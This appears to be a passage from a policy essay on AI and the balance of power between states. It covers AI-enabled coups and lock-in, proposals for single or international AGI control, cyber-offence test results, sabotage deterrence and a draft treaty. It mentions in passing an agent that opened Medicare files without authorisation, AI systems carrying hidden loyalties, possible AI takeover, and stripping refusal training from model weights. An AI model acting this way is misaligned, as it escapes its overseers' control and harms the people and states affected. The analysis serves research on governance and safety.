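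AI could remove the problem of succession. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that a ruler could store many copies of an exact description of his aims and use error correction to keep them from changing. AI systems built to pursue those aims could then run the police, army and courts long after his death. The argument requires AI systems that reliably pursue the aims they are given, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

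AI could also make it easier to seize power. Coups need many people to cooperate. In August 1991 the plotters against Gorbachev formally controlled the Soviet army and secret police, but officers would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI might remove this need for cooperation. The head of a government or company could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other institutions later adopt, or a small group could keep the best systems for itself and use them to plan the takeover.

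Their remedies include rules that forbid AI systems to assist a coup, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and access to advanced systems for several branches of government at once. They are close to republican practice because they give the same powers to bodies that can oppose one another. A constitution that divides power on paper could still fail if every court, ministry and regiment came to depend on one company's AI. The earlier comparison of war with tyranny would then have to allow for tyranny being more likely and lasting much longer.

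No known coup has relied on AI in this way, so the size of the danger is a matter of judgement. The danger exists even in a world of many states, because a dictator who took over the country that has the best AI might then use that AI to dominate the others.

### A decisive lead for one state or coalition

The proposals for single control mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Whoever builds it first might not gain control of anything. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) lists one possible outcome in which competitors soon catch up and governments adapt without much difficulty. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could also take over by itself.

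Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made an influential case for democracies to lead in AI in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of advanced chips, keep them from its adversaries and develop powerful AI quickly. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, but offer the economic and medical benefits to countries that supported it. More and more countries would join, until the remaining rivals did better by accepting the offer than by competing.

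This plan has an advantage over Craig's world state because it does not need Russia and China to agree at the start. But a government that expects to lose its independence has a reason to act before the coalition's lead becomes decisive, for example by sabotaging data centres. Bostrom had warned in his note on singletons that trying to create one by force would be dangerous if its opponents still had significant power. The lead would also have to last long enough for the coalition to use it, which is uncertain.

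Even a clear lead may give less control than its supporters expect. When only the United States had atomic bombs, it could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own without starting a war, which Truman was unwilling to do. A coalition with better AI would face the same choice if China refused its offer, unless AI could disarm China without a war.

No outside power could check a coalition that succeeded, but its members might check one another, because they control different parts of the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, and American companies design them. An American president who ignored his partners would risk losing that supply. This risk is a restraint, but it would weaken if AI helped the United States build its own machines and factories.

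Amodei recognised that democracies could misuse their advantage at home. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that they should not use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. Courts and elections would have to enforce those limits, so the safety of everyone under the coalition's influence would depend on the constitution of its strongest member, even though foreigners cannot vote in that member's elections.

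### One national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at OpenAI, wanted the American government to take charge of developing advanced AI. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) he predicted that it would do so by about 2027 or 2028, through a partnership with the leading companies like the Pentagon's with aircraft makers. He argued that companies could not protect their systems from Chinese spies. He also argued that American companies racing each other could not risk pausing for safety, whereas a single project well ahead of China could use some of its lead to solve safety problems. He thought a military chain of command under an elected president was safer than leaving such power to a company's chief executive.

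In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. It said less about safety than Aschenbrenner did and presented the goal mainly as winning a race.

Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, opposed a single Western AI project in December 2024. Hadshar, Davidson and their colleagues agreed that it would reduce racing between Western companies. But it might make China race harder, and they thought concentrating power in one organisation was the greater danger. While several companies have comparable systems, each can expose another's misconduct or help the government resist it. If the government merges the companies, it removes these rivals and becomes the only customer for what they build.

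Aschenbrenner answers that America's constitutional checks have lasted for more than two centuries. But those checks worked poorly during the Manhattan Project. Congress paid about two billion dollars for it, mostly without knowing its purpose. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an investigation of wartime spending, began asking about a mysterious plant in Washington State, but stopped when the Secretary of War asked him to. He learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945.

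A national AI project would need similar secrecy to keep out spies, so few members of Congress or judges would know enough to restrain it. Congress could give its own inspectors access and require a court's consent for certain uses. But it would have to do this before the project succeeded, since a president who controlled the only such system would have little reason to agree. Until Congress acted, the project would be a hierarchy in practice, even within a democratic state.

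### One international project

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, tries to keep the benefits of a monopoly without giving it to one country. He describes Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) as work in progress that he does not plan to pursue. In the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he writes that the project should have a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in fact, and should make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. He attributes most of the gains to these two features. He adds that the project should avoid major irreversible decisions where possible.

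His preferred model is Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to own and run a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model for AGI than the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce, rather than for war or pure science. The United States had most of the technology in 1964 and began with about 61 per cent of Intelsat's votes. But important decisions needed votes exceeding the largest member's by 12.5 percentage points, so the United States could block them but needed the support of some partners to pass them.

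Intelsat shows that a leading country may accept restraints if it keeps a large share and gains customers. Later agreements capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. But the Soviet Union refused to join and set up its own organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. A second satellite system did no harm, but a second AGI project would defeat the purpose of a monopoly. Losing a vote about satellites never threatened American independence, whereas an American government that thought itself a year from AGI would have much more to lose by sharing it, as Truman's advisers did with the bomb.

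MacAskill allows for a monopoly "de facto or de jure". A de jure monopoly would need China's agreement, but the United States and its allies could hold a de facto one. That would be a decisive lead with better rules among the countries holding it. The objections to a coalition would apply again, although the allies would have more protection from one another than under the plan in Amodei's essay.

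Negotiation may take too long. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes that companies continue to develop AGI while people and governments around the world buy their shares. The companies would follow stricter corporate rules and work within a framework set by their government, with measures to reduce the risk of expropriation. The paper describes this model as very imperfect but more practical than Intelsat if AGI is close. Spreading the profits widely would give more countries a reason not to sabotage the work. The model would do less to control a president who ordered the company to build weapons, because foreign shareholders would have to rely on his country's courts.

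### When a divided authority is still a hierarchy

An international project could divide control of an AI model through the system's technical design as well as its voting rules. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a secret key into n shares so that any k of them can reconstruct it, while fewer than k reveal nothing about it. The founders could encrypt the model and give each member government one share of the key. No government could then run the model alone, and if n − k + 1 governments refused, nobody could run it. The table gives the results for nine members.

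| Shares needed to run the model | Members who can block its use together | Members whom the others can ignore |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of nine, every member has a veto, as the five permanent members of the Security Council do. A threshold of five would let a bare majority use the model against the other four. No threshold avoids both problems, but a middle value such as six or seven would at least force a would-be ruler to win over several independent governments. Bostrom suggests a similar arrangement for surveillance, in which the system works only with the permission of several independent parties.

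Such an authority would be a negarchy among its members if enough of them had the means to block an abuse. Dividing the decryption key among them does not guarantee this, because someone has to decrypt the model before running it, and the data centre's guards might then copy it and use the copy without any further vote. Under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, a government that seized an atomic plant would still have needed months to make a bomb, giving the others time to respond, but a member that stole a finished AI model could use it at once.

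The members would therefore need some strength of their own outside the project, such as separate computing centres, police and armies that did not depend on its AI. A member could use the same resources to break away and start a rival project. MacAskill's two aims conflict here, since a stricter monopoly leaves the members less able to check it.

People in countries outside the project would have no share of the key. A coalition whose members restrained one another could still rule them unchecked, as the American Union ruled the Cherokees. Admitting every country would give their governments a share, but citizens of a dictatorship would gain little from a share held by the dictator.

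## How far AI makes states vulnerable to one another, 2025 and 2026

Proposals for a single authority over AI and proposals for mutual restraint both assume that AI lets states do one another grave harm, or soon will. In Deudney's scheme, the harm would have to approach what nuclear weapons can do, since he thinks separate states can survive anything less than intense violence interdependence. It also matters whether all states are vulnerable. Governments that are all vulnerable have something to gain from binding one another, but one that could protect itself while the others stayed vulnerable might prefer to rule them.

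Most of the public evidence about harm concerns attacks on computer networks.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated networks and lets AI models attack them. In a test called "The Last Ones", a model starts with access to a small company's network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model averaged 16. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' exercises.

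AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model soon did better and also completed "Cooling Tower", a test built around industrial control systems. These systems run pumps and turbines, so breaking into them is closer to violence than stealing a company's files.

These two networks had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, which imitates that of a company doing sensitive research. AISI divided it into three separately managed parts, protected the traffic between machines, installed software that blocks suspicious activity, and planted no route for an attacker to find. The models had no login details and had to gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports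 that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

| Test | Reported | Defences | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | None | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | None | Newer Mythos Preview, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | None | Newer Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | Automatic only | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

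GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated fault. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours, and GPT-6 Astra about 43.

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which normally make them refuse such work. No human team was watching the network, the software lacked recent security updates, and a Windows feature that protects passwords was off. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up mistake also put the models further inside the network than AISI had intended. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well they break in from outside, or whether they can evade people who are looking for them. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber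 Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency for network defence, warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation.

These limits are less reassuring when the attacker is a government. Its own hackers or spies could get the model inside a network, and it could choose badly defended targets. Haigh himself thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

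Irregular, a security firm that evaluates AI models, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges in a set based on real software and hardware, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult class, which suggests that the best-protected systems were still out of reach.

### Attacks on real networks, and an agent that no government sent

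In late November 2026, Britain's pensions and welfare ministry took down some of its online services after a cyberattack. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools, according to Daily Sabah's *Cyberattack on UK's pensions department 'enabled' by AI*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission.

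The damage to the British ministry seems to have been modest. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that payments continued and that the ministry had found no evidence of lost customer data, though it was still investigating. The government had not named an attacker or the AI tools involved. The article also reports that the NCSC had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. These attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited old weaknesses and did nothing that ordinary attackers could not do.

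AI can also cause trouble across a border without anyone deciding to attack. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, opened files on an Australian portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. No government had ordered it to. AISI has also reported unsanctioned actions by agents in one of its exercises, with seven models and 122 runs.

The Medicare incident is a problem for any theory that treats states as the only actors, even though opening files isn't violence. Australia could not have deterred the agent by threatening the United States, because no American official had chosen to send it. A promise between governments not to attack each other would not have prevented the incident either. Governments would have to answer for what companies do from their territory. Canada did so after an arbitration tribunal held it responsible in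 1941 for fumes from a private smelter that had damaged farms in Washington State.

Misunderstanding is also a danger. Stanislav Petrov knew which country's missiles his screen appeared to show, but if a stray AI agent turned up in a power station's control system during a crisis, officials would have to guess whether a rival had sent it.

### The distance from disruption to destruction

None of these events comes close to destroying a state. The most expensive cyberattack so far, NotPetya, did not involve AI. Russian military intelligence released it in Ukraine in June 2017, and it spread through companies around the world, stopped much of the shipping firm Maersk's business and did about 10 billion dollars of damage. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut the power to some 225,000 Ukrainian customers, but engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. After a cyberattack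 by criminals disabled a London blood-testing company in 2024, a hospital trust found that a delayed test result had contributed to a patient's death. But no country could survive years of nuclear attacks the way Ukraine has survived years of Russian cyberattacks.

AI could increase the scale of cyberattacks. Thousands of AI agents might attack electricity, water, hospitals and banks at once, and repair crews who can restart thirty substations would be overwhelmed by three thousand. A national blackout lasting weeks in winter could kill a great many people. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that AI might produce a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. They call the advantage this would bring "subnuclear dominance" because the victim could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

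Nobody has demonstrated such a weapon in public. Keeping a power grid down takes more than an administrator's password on one network, and different utilities use different equipment, some of which operators can run manually. But the NCSC expects AI-powered malware to feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. Even if it is right, one such attack might resemble the London case more than a national collapse.

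AI might also help people make biological weapons, but this would increase the threat from small groups more than the threat large states pose to one another. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme without AI. A government that released a contagious disease would also have trouble keeping it away from its own population. Small groups could never have run a programme that large, and Bostrom calls the danger of their gaining such weapons a Type-1 vulnerability.

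### How far apart the leaders and followers are

The means of attack are spreading quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of about four to fourteen months. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. This comparison is older and harder to interpret, because a two per cent gap in test scores could be trivial or could separate a model that finishes an attack from one that fails at the last step.

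Another measure is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best models. In tests during 2025, AISI found a lag of six to ten months at cyber tasks. Haigh puts it at four to six months, based on AISI's later work, and expects open models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027. Because its comparison covered progress only up to February 2026, AISI does not claim to know whether open models will reproduce the larger jumps that followed.

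A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up control of who uses it. Many of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so this lag is also a rough guide to China's position, although Chinese laboratories may have better models they have not released. Open models could soon give smaller countries dangerous tools without their having to develop any.

The difference in computing power is much larger. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China about 15 per cent. Their list covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have reasons to hide their machines, so the five-to-one ratio is uncertain.

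That ratio matters more for developing the next model than for attacking with an existing one. Ten thousand attacks like those on Zero Energy would cost about 1.7 million dollars at GPT-6.2 Astra's price of 168 dollars a run. Attacks on real networks would take more runs, and many would fail, but even a hundred times that sum is small for a government. China's shortage of chips therefore does not protect American networks once China has a good enough model.

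The United States and China were already exposed to each other's hackers before these models existed. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. Chinese officials accuse American intelligence of similar intrusions. Most other countries can suffer attacks from both powers and do little in return. North Korea is an exception. It has skilled hackers and few online services to lose, so in an exchange of cyberattacks it might do more harm to South Korea than it received. Hobbes's remark that the weakest can kill the strongest applies here only in a much milder form.

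### Could a short lead become decisive?

If these gaps are all that matter, no country will be safe from the others for long. A country that develops a dangerous capability six months before its rivals can use the time to repair its own networks, but the rivals will have the capability before most companies have replaced their old equipment.

A six-month lead could mean more if AI did much of the work of developing AI. Better models would then produce still better models sooner, and the leader would enter this faster period first. Let L be the lead in months and T the time in which some measure of ability doubles. If the follower travels the same path L months later, the leader's advantage at any moment is about

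2^(L/T).

The table assumes a six-month lead. The first two doubling times are AISI's estimates from November 2025 and February 2026 for the length of cyber tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. The other two are hypothetical.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The follower is never more than six months behind, but in the last case the leader would have half a year with systems far more capable than any its rival could use to defend itself. However, a 64-fold advantage in task length does not mean 64 times the military power. The formula also assumes that the follower keeps up the same pace and neither steals the leader's model nor runs short of chips.

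AISI's estimates do show progress getting faster. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat even the 4.7-month trend, though AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new one. Only six of its test tasks lasted eight hours or more, so the recent figures are imprecise. Software results from METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete alone, imply that this length doubles about every four months. But companies were also buying many more chips and spending more on training during these years, so the faster progress could come from AI speeding up its own development or simply from the extra spending.

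More direct evidence from 2025 pointed to small effects. In May, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests computer code, had cut the training time of Google's main models by 1 per cent. In July, METR published a trial in which 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the trial is a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' speed today, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them, including those of staff at AI companies. Burnham said AISI had warned him that AI systems could begin developing their own AI tools, which is a forecast rather than a measurement.

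Whether such a process would keep accelerating depends partly on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure this with a number, r, which is how many times software performance doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, AI systems doing the research could keep speeding up their own improvement without more chips, but if it is below 1, each round brings a smaller gain and the process slows. Eth and Davidson thought r was probably above 1, but they had little data, and their conclusion is weaker if testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power.

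Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also lists physical limits on AI development, such as the supply of chip factories, machines that print chips, electricity, and electricians to build data centres. AI programs cannot copy these as they can copy themselves. But the limits do not affect every country equally. If a shortage of computing power holds research back, the country with five times as much may pull ahead.

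A much better model would still not protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues use "strategic monopoly" only for an advantage that would provide this protection, and they suggest that AI might achieve it by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers or by making missile defence work. Either would reduce R, the damage that an enemy can still do after a first strike. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines hidden at sea, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The attacker would find all ten only about 35 per cent of the time. With a 99 per cent chance for each, it would find them all about 90 per cent of the time, which still leaves a one-in-ten risk that at least one submarine, carrying dozens of warheads, would survive.

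Tracking submarines across an ocean takes sensors, and stopping missiles takes interceptors and radars. Building these takes years, and satellites can see some of the work, as they saw the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, so a rival would have time to add missiles or change how it hides them. A hidden attack on the computers that carry launch orders would give less warning. But the attacker could not rehearse it on the real system without risking discovery, and could lose its own cities if the attack did not work everywhere the first time.

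The leads researchers have measured are therefore unlikely to be decisive at the present pace. A decisive lead would be much more likely if doubling times fell to weeks and the leader could both keep its model from being stolen and turn research into working weapons within months. There is little evidence for any of these three conditions yet, and nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of all three together. Governments may act on the possibility anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb. They expect a similar fear to lead states to sabotage one another's AI projects, a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction.

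### AI and nuclear weapons compared

Most of this literature compares AI to nuclear weapons. The comparison helps explain the incentives to race, but the two technologies differ in ways that affect both deterrence and agreements.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI used for attack |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Inspectors can count missiles and measure nuclear material | Satellites can see large data centres but not what runs in them |
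| Attribution | Radar and satellites trace a missile launch within minutes | Investigators may need months, and may not agree |
| Defence | No reliable defence against a large attack | Owners can repair flaws, disconnect systems and restore copies |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies, and anyone for open models |

The difficulty of identifying an attacker seriously weakens deterrence. Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia for the NotPetya cyberattack in February 2018, almost eight months after it happened. A government that expects to stay anonymous for that long has less reason to fear retaliation, and one that wants to start a war between two others might try to imitate one of them. A government could not hide or disguise its role this way if it launched a missile from a known silo, although it might if it launched one from a submarine.

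The most hopeful difference is that the AI capabilities that help attackers find flaws can also help defenders fix them. Engineers at AISI spent two weeks using advanced models to search a test copy of their own research platform for flaws. They found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But defenders have to repair many systems, while an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable, and the NCSC now wants organisations to fix known flaws within hours. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* also cautions that tests in artificial environments give a limited picture of real use, which applies to defence as much as to attack.

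The comparison with 1945 is least exact on ownership, because private companies own the leading AI models. Ferguson counts about five companies in the race, though perhaps only two matter, and at most a dozen. The American government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, so it could at least offer to hand them over. A president who promised to limit AI would first need to control companies whose products millions of people use at work. These companies can also restrain governments, since they decide which safeguards their models have and who may use the models without those safeguards, but this check weakens as open models catch up.

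AI has so far demonstrably added only weak violence interdependence between states, measured by how much destruction an attacker can deliver and how quickly. It makes disruption, which sometimes kills people, cheaper and faster. The 2026 tests make it reasonable to forecast strong interdependence, in which AI-run attacks could cripple a country's infrastructure for weeks, but nobody has yet shown that it exists. The claim that AI by itself puts states in a first anarchy rests on forecasts about systems that no one has built.

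Nuclear weapons already make violence interdependence intense among the United States, Russia and China, so AI can add little to the harm they could do one another. AI would matter most to them if it made one of them safe from the others' missiles. Their vulnerability would then no longer be mutual, and the protected state would lose its main security reason for accepting restraint.

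## Proposals for mutual restraint over AI, 2025 and 2026

A government that fears a rival's AI project can try to sabotage it before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the threat of sabotage alone could keep any great power from seeking a strategic monopoly. Other writers would rather have the leading state limit itself in ways its rivals can observe, or have the United States and China sign a treaty. The two governments' agreements so far have mostly been to hold talks.

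### Mutual assured AI malfunction

If the United States built a superintelligence and kept control of it, China would be at its mercy. If the United States lost control of it, China might be destroyed along with everyone else. China has reason to stop the project in both cases, and the United States would have the same reasons to stop a Chinese one. A government that understands this should expect its rival to stop any such project, so it has little reason to start one.

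Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks from least to most severe. First, spies read the developers' messages and break into their phones. Next, hackers or blackmailed insiders secretly spoil the training data or make chips fail more often. The victim may not notice this sabotage, because training runs go wrong for many innocent reasons. A state then openly deletes code or attacks the power and cooling of a data centre. Missile strikes come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary. The last step is a wider conflict that includes targets unrelated to AI. They doubt that a developer could escape by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long and hackers could still get in.

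How readily a state would climb these steps depends on what each one costs. Let q be the chance that the rival's project would end in disaster for the state, F the loss if it did, s the chance that sabotage would prevent this, and C the expected cost of sabotage, including retaliation. A state that weighs only these things will attack if

C < sqF.

Suppose F is 100. A secret cyberattack that costs 2 and works half the time is worthwhile once q passes 4 per cent, while a missile strike that costs 40 and works 80 per cent of the time is worthwhile only once q passes 50 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to expand their stock of cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. The low threshold for a cyberattack makes the threat of sabotage believable, but it also gives a state reason to attack on slight suspicion, and the target may turn out to be an ordinary commercial project.

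Sabotage is also a weak threat unless it causes long delays, and attacks on nuclear programmes have a mixed record of doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to a secret enrichment programme that inspectors missed for years. An AI developer could also move its work somewhere less visible and restore a damaged model from a copy.

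*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the threat of sabotage works only if key decision-makers already believe in it, and there may always be one who has not heard of it. A leader who does not expect sabotage will not hold back, and may mistake it for the start of a war. Such deterrence is also likely to be temporary, because chips and algorithms keep improving. The paper also warns that states would want AI systems that strongly favour their own side while policing rivals, and that such systems might be more inclined to seek power for themselves. It acknowledges that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation too, so these objections do not show that a race would be safer.

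Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats because they doubt that states would restrain one another by agreement. They argue that a voluntary halt once AI systems showed dangerous abilities would fail because armed forces want exactly those abilities. They think a treaty without verification would be "toothless", since each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. Hobbes made much the same argument about agreements that no one can enforce, but he would have given the power of enforcement to a sovereign, whereas MAIM leaves it with each state.

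This makes MAIM a form of deterrence under anarchy rather than a negarchy, because the parties have no agreed limits or shared means of enforcement. Each government decides for itself which projects are too dangerous, finds out about them by spying, and attacks on its own authority. Each is restrained only while the others can attack its data centres. If the United States learned to protect its data centres, it could go ahead with a dangerous project while China's remained open to attack.

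Some of the measures Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for keeping the standoff stable would move it towards negarchy. They want formal understandings against fortifying data centres, similar to the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence. They would also like rivals to inspect one another's projects, perhaps with AI systems that examine the code on site and report only whether it complies, and they mention joint off-switches. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope it will end in a slow development of superintelligence supervised by several powers, which would negotiate how to share the benefits. That would require much of the reciprocal restraint they call implausible. They would probably answer that the threat of sabotage makes cooperation worthwhile, as the fear of nuclear war did for arms control.

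### A promise not to dominate

China would have less reason for sabotage if it believed that a much stronger United States would leave it alone. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could make this believable. Under their proposal, the United States could keep its lead but would bind itself not to use AI to threaten another state's survival, which they call "trampling". They argue that this would benefit the United States by making a preventive attack less likely.

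Ordinary promises do poorly here. Patell and Guest model a leading state that may be restrained or aggressive, and a rival that cannot tell which and has to decide whether to attack before the leader becomes dominant. Let V be what an aggressive leader would gain by trampling the rival, and m what it would lose by breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if

m ≥ V.

If V is 100 and the damage to its reputation is 10, a state will break its word. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and a state that dominates the world has little to fear from foreign disapproval. Spending money in advance as a sign of good faith works no better. An aggressive leader would also pay 10 now to avoid a war and gain 100 later, so the rival cannot tell from the payment which kind of leader it faces. Leaders also change, so a rival that trusts this president still cannot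 be sure of the next one.

A rival may not need complete reassurance. Patell and Guest note that it may doubt whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get it, and whether the United States would use it to trample others. If Chinese leaders put these chances at 80, 70 and 50 per cent, each assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance of all three is 28 per cent. If American measures lowered the last figure to 30 per cent, the combined chance would fall to about 17 per cent, which would be enough to prevent a war if China would attack only when it was above 20 per cent.

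Patell and Guest think the United States could begin some measures soon, mostly changes to its own institutions. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that govern their models' behaviour, and the government could make removing it a slow and public process. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, including a non-nuclear one. The law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI systems might meet neither condition. The Pentagon could also stop placing AI-derived weapons in its most secret category of programmes, about which it informs only a few committee leaders and their staff. Informing so few people can hardly reassure a foreign government, even though they may know more than Senator Truman learned about the Manhattan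 Project in 1943.

Rivals could observe some of these changes without learning what American AI systems can do. They would have to confirm that the systems they know about cannot or will not help violate their sovereignty, and that no hidden systems exist. Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse certain requests. Ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout the United States. Even a model that respected sovereignty might help build a successor that did not.

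The more speculative proposals would give someone outside the United States leverage over it. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. This arrangement comes closest to mutual restraint, because another government could punish a violation. American companies are already building large data centres in Abu Dhabi, but a host that depends on American protection would probably not dare destroy them. An aggressive United States might also retake the chips by force.

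Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties. Their precedent is a 2015 Security Council resolution under which sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted otherwise. Britain, France and Germany invoked the resolution in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions. Automatic penalties therefore still depend on governments being willing to enforce them. Patell and Guest leave open how several countries could bind themselves jointly, which would matter to an American president asked to accept such risks alone.

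### A treaty with limits and inspectors

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, has published a detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. People could keep using existing models.

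The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It measures computing power in H100s, which are widely used AI chips made by the American company Nvidia.

| Activity | Limit | What the draft requires above it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping chips together or linking them | 16 H100s or the equivalent | A monitored facility |
| Training a new model | 10²² FLOP | Approval, monitoring and approved methods |
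| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the draft's limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would own that many.

The limit on chips is meant to make illegal training impractically slow. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, but only about two weeks to perform 10²². A small hidden cluster could therefore easily evade the approval requirement, though not the outright ban.

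Inspectors would first have to find the existing chips. Police and intelligence agencies would compare sales records with electricity use, question whistleblowers and inspect sites at short notice. New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. Inspectors would then need continuing access to the data centres to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually do some of this checking, but the technology is at an early stage.

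Counting chips will not be enough if better methods let each chip achieve more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 chips could do after three years what would have taken 432 at the start. The draft therefore prohibits research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and propose monitoring them through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. Lilienthal's consultants had wanted to avoid such monitoring of individual scientists.

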